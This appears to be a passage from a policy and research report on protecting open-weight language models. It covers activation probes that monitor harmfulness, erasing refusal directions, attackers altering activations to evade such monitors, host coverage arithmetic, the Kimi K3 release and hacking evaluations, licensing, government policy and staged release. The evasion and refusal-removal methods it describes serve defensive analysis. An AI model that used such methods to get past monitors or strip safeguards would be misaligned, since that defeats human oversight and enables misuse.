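The other defenses probably affect monitors differently. Longer refusals brought the average activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together in all three models. In Llama 2, for example, the distance between them fell from 112 to 75. This might make a probe less accurate, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how much the activations vary within each class. Aliases would probably make a probe built for an earlier version of the model ineffective, because the signal it detects has changed. The developer could tell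 hosts what to look for instead, but attackers could use that information too.

Decoys might make monitoring easier. The added neurons respond strongly to harmful requests, so a mean-difference probe on the defended model would mostly detect the decoy and might separate harmful from harmless requests very well. An attacker who erased the decoy would make that probe ineffective, but the model would still refuse if the defense worked as intended. However, a host that tried to strengthen refusal by steering with the mean difference would mostly be adding the decoy, which doesn't cause refusal. Muhamed and colleagues leave testing decoys alongside separate monitors to future work.

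Auditors who measure a safety gap by erasing the refusal direction may underestimate how dangerous a defended model is. They can fine-tune the model instead, since these defenses barely resist fine-tuning, but crude fine-tuning can make the model's answers worse and so hide some of its ability.

### Keeping harmfulness readable

The conflict between hiding safety directions and monitoring the model would largely disappear if the model kept its representation of harmfulness readable by anyone but controlled refusal in some other way. This may be possible, because the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the best one for steering it, and models seem to encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

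Brugere and colleagues tested this more directly by erasing the direction that the better classifier uses, which still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. In the undefended model, this produced a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 from erasing the mean difference, even though the classifier's direction separated the classes slightly better. In the defended model, it produced a score of only 0.036, so erasing the direction that best identified harmful requests did little to remove refusal.

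If that result holds for larger models, a developer could release a defended model together with a ready-made probe. The probe would show attackers where the model represents harmfulness, which was the earlier concern about publishing one, but here that knowledge gave them almost no advantage. However, the result covers only one small model and one way of using the direction. An attacker might find a better use for the probe, such as a starting point for further search.

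Harmfulness may also remain readable in a model's activations after an attacker has removed its refusals. Kuo and colleagues plotted activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in a small Llama model altered this way. The two groups were clearly distinct before the model began to reply. As it wrote, the activations for harmful requests that it answered moved toward those for harmless ones. The plot doesn't show how well a probe would perform, but if the pattern is general, a host that monitors modified models should score the request before the reply begins. A probe that scores only the reply's tokens, like the one Anthropic built for its own models, might miss more harmful exchanges on a modified model.

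An attacker could also hide harmfulness on purpose. Luke Bailey and co-authors have shown that a model's activations can change enough to evade this kind of monitor while its behavior stays the same. Brugere and colleagues cite this result as a precedent for their own method. Someone who uploads a modified model to a hosting company could try this against the company's probe. The company would be safer if a separate model also read the text of some conversations, because the uploader can't alter that model's activations.

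## Who can apply the shared tools once weights are public

A hosting company can back up its probe with a second monitor only because it controls the machines that run both. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs a copy decides whether to monitor it and whether to strengthen or remove its refusals.

### From the developer to a private machine

Developers usually publish a model by uploading it to a repository such as Hugging Face. Inference providers download it, run it on their own machines and sell access. Businesses build it into products, using either a provider or their own hardware, and some people run it privately.

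| Who has the model | What they can do | What they can't do | How an attacker avoids them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Test, alter, delay or cancel it | Foresee every later modification | By waiting for the release |
| Developer after release | Monitor its own service or shut it down | Recall copies | By using any other copy |
| Repository | Scan, label or remove files | See how people use them | By getting the file elsewhere |
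| Inference provider | Monitor and steer every request, close accounts, stop offering the model | See requests sent elsewhere | By using another provider or a private machine |
| Business user | Monitor and steer its own product, test the model | Affect anyone else's copy | By not using the product |
| Private user | All of this, on one copy | Affect anyone else's copy | Not applicable, since the attacker may be the user |

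A developer loses most of its control over a model on the day it releases the weights. Governments lose control too, because they can no longer act through a single company. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that the US government abruptly withdrew two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026 over security concerns. It couldn't have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

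Repositories can remove models that break their content policies, but Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to identify them. Testing thousands of models for tampering takes a lot of computation, and new ones are uploaded all the time.

A business can take precautions with its own copy of a model. The delivery company DoorDash told a congressional investigation that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks model files with cryptographic hashes (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it would reveal a tampered copy but not whether the original was safe. Other businesses train the model further, as Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did when it built its own model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Such training can weaken safeguards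 unintentionally.

### How much a monitor covers

The share of harmful requests that a monitor stops depends on how many of them reach it:

share stopped = share passing through hosts that run the monitor × share the monitor catches

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks. If 70% of all harmful requests pass through hosts that run it, it stops 63% of them (0.7 × 0.9). If only 10% do, it stops 9%. In the second case, improving the monitor to catch 99% would raise the total only to 9.9%. Persuading enough hosts to run it that coverage doubles would raise the total to 18%.

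Nobody knows what share of open-weight model use passes through companies that could monitor it. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the American requests, measured in tokens, that went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. That figure shows that a lot of use does pass through such companies, but it leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. The congressional report that Uren describes warns that such data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese open-weight models are.

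Even a good estimate of the hosts' share of ordinary use could overstate the monitor's effect, because people making harmful requests have a reason to avoid hosts. If hosts handled 80% of all requests but only 20% of the harmful ones, the monitor would stop 18% of the harmful requests. Some people whose requests are blocked will also try again elsewhere. If half of the blocked requests in the first example later succeeded on a private machine, the monitor would stop about 32% of harmful requests instead of 63%.

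The formula underrates hosts because it leaves out their ability to close accounts. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests, and the chances are independent, someone who sends five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of evading it every time. The chances often won't be independent, since an attacker who finds a disguise that works can keep using it. But a clumsy user would probably lose the account quickly.

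### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. During those eleven days, Moonshot could monitor every request and could still have cancelled the weights release. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on July 23, four days before the weights were released.

The agencies found that K3 was the best open-weight model they had tested at hacking, though well behind the best closed models. In one test, models had to write working attacks for known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In 41 tasks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which was the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

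In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so this is stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly defended companies than to large ones. The assessment was also preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

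The agencies tested the American models without the external safeguards that customers would normally face. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so they would give little protection to a provider that relied on them. Moonshot still controlled the service at that point, so unless the testers had special access, the company either wasn't running an effective monitor for hacking or had chosen not to block hacking requests.

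Governments could also move faster. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from AISI. It adds that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. Faster testing isn't enough, though, because neither agency could have made Moonshot delay K3's release.

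By the end of July 27, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). An attacker could avoid one provider's monitor by switching to another provider, so a single unmonitored provider would undo much of the protection from monitoring at the other six.

### Models too large for a home computer

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. That is 65 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which is large for a home computer. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more specialized chips. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore need a provider, which gives providers leverage they don't have with smaller models.

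Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism calls a model's size a logistics barrier, not a safety property. Researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, so size alone doesn't seem to stop people from removing safeguards. Someone could run an altered Kimi K3 in a country with permissive laws and sell access to anyone with an account.

A hosting company could afford to run such a service. Suppose a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, an invented price. Renting 64 would then cost $256 an hour, or about $184,000 a month. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a host with 1,000 customers could cover it by charging each about $184 a month. A small group that didn't need speed could use fewer chips. Eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, and at the same price they would cost $768 a day.

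A model's size is still a partial barrier, because a host that advertises to customers, takes payments and rents dozens of chips gives investigators much more to follow than a file on a laptop does. Size also delays wider access, but the barrier weakens as chips improve and as developers use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, to fit more ability into less hardware.

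Moonshot can also influence providers through its license. The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* Hugging Face page requires any company that sells access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold. Moonshot could use these agreements to require monitoring, but the license itself only requires users to obey the law, and its other conditions are mostly about revenue and credit. Companies that use K3 internally and hosts below the threshold don't need an agreement.

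The agreements could also help the US government. Officials may struggle to ban plain downloads, because courts might treat a published file as information that the government has no power to block. A contract with a Chinese company is an ordinary transaction, which sanctions or trade rules can restrict more easily. But the host that matters most for misuse would be one that ignores both the license and American law. Licenses may not deter such users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms forbade it.

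### What governments ask of developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the European Union's main guide for developers, is a voluntary document meant to help them comply with the EU AI Act. The version published in July 2025 advised developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encouraged developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards built in before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because these models are hard to monitor afterwards. This focuses effort where developers have the most control, but does little about the many changes other people make later.

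American policy places fewer requirements on open-weight models. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 allows the government to examine some models up to 30 days before release. But the testing plan that the White House described to companies on August 4 is voluntary and covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improve sharply. The administration still strongly supported open weights on November 24, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

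The plan therefore leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most. The administration supports these models mainly for economic reasons, because they give startups cheaper and more dependable options than closed products do.

The US government has put more pressure on users of Chinese models than on developers who release open weights. An order made public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. The administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In November, two Republican House committee chairs called for banning such models from all federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

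Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the largest American developers' prices. It cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Such bans may protect government data or reduce dependence on China, but they would do little to prevent misuse, because rules for federal contractors don't apply to criminals with private copies.

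### Developers who try to break their own models

Hadley wants every developer of an advanced open-weight model to try removing its safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict the release or abandon it. He knows of no major release for which the developer has published such a test. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss were close to what he proposes, and Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running such tests before release.

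One objection to a pass-or-fail test of whether safeguards can be removed is that, judging by TamperBench, nearly every model would fail. The release decision would then depend only on the model's capability. A developer could more usefully report how much work and skill removal takes and how badly it damages the model. But researchers have no agreed way to measure the work. Some count training steps, others tokens, computation or effort, so two developers' figures might not be comparable.

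Developers may also design safeguards to pass the test. Casper and colleagues say that researchers often report defenses that resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defenses last only several hundred training steps when other people attack them. This is a good reason to have outsiders run the tests. It would also help if the tests covered weight editing, model merging and compression as well as fine-tuning. Most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, and no current set of tests covers all four.

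Publishing the results probably wouldn't tell attackers much, though it could point them to the weakest model. Anyone can try a shared procedure on a new model within hours of its release, and a developer can publish the outcome without the details of the attack.

### Duties for repositories and hosts

Hadley also wants legal or professional duties to extend to repositories, hosting platforms and inference providers. For example, providers could check customers who make large-scale use of models without refusals. The coverage calculation supports this, since requiring every host to run even a mediocre monitor might stop more harm than improving the best monitor.

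Hosts have commercial reasons to resist monitoring. They sell access to the same public models, and competition pushes their prices toward the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A host that pays for monitoring and turns away some legitimate customers loses business to one that does neither. A rule covering all domestic hosts would remove this disadvantage among them, but not against hosts abroad. Probes would keep the cost of monitoring down, though a small host might still struggle to provide the staff needed to review alarms.

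The duty would also be hard to define. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't see its customers' requests, and requiring it to monitor them would remove the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to rent such machines. Some security teams have legitimate uses for models without refusals, so checking who the customer is would be more sensible than banning the models.

Repositories and hosts first have to recognize an altered model, whose name may not reveal the change. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A repository or host could use these to learn that an unfamiliar file descends from K3, then test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in a model. The mark has to be in the weights, because users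 can switch off marks that depend on how the model picks its words. Researchers are still working out how to make marks in the weights both hard to remove and hard to notice.

Removing altered models from repositories more aggressively wouldn't eliminate the copies kept elsewhere, but it would make them less convenient to find and use.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot's eleven-day delay with K3 followed this pattern, whatever the company's reasons for it. This approach is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights, and Moonshot had already promised to publish them by July 27 before the agencies reported. Eleven days is also a short time to discover misuse that people are trying to hide.

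Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that in future only verified users might get the weights of some models, a little like restricted access to medical databases. But one leak would defeat the restriction. If 2,000 verified users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%.

Technical forms of partial release are meant to avoid that problem. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody could run the whole model without sending requests to that server. In experiments on small models, however, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions. The method is also slow, because a language model would have to contact the server for every token. If each exchange took a twentieth of a second, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take an extra 50 seconds. Another idea is to publish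 the model in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare inputs for it, but current techniques can handle only tens of millions of weights, and K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring American developers to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In exchange, developers would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. This answers a common objection to restricting releases, that customers will use Chinese models instead. But a promised date creates pressure to approve the release, so the evaluators would need the power to refuse it.

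### Publishing methods that work on many models

Researchers have to decide what to publish about methods that carry over between models. Keeping the mean-difference method secret would achieve nothing now, because attackers already know it. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions apply better to new work, such as a finished tool that needs no expertise, or an attack that defeats a defense developers have just begun to use. Researchers could publish the finding and its measured effect but withhold the tool.

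If the details of an attack are withheld, defenders may go on trusting a defense that has failed. Sharing them privately could still leave out small hosts and independent researchers. Casper and colleagues think that openness about methods and evaluations, as well as weights, is essential to managing the risks of open models.

Computer security has a partial solution: a researcher reports a flaw to the program's maker and waits for a fix before publishing the flaw. Nobody can fix published weights this way, but hosts can add a monitor or retrain a probe in a few weeks, and developers can delay releases that depend on the broken defense. However, the researcher would have to notify many hosts instead of one company, and each extra recipient makes an early leak more likely.
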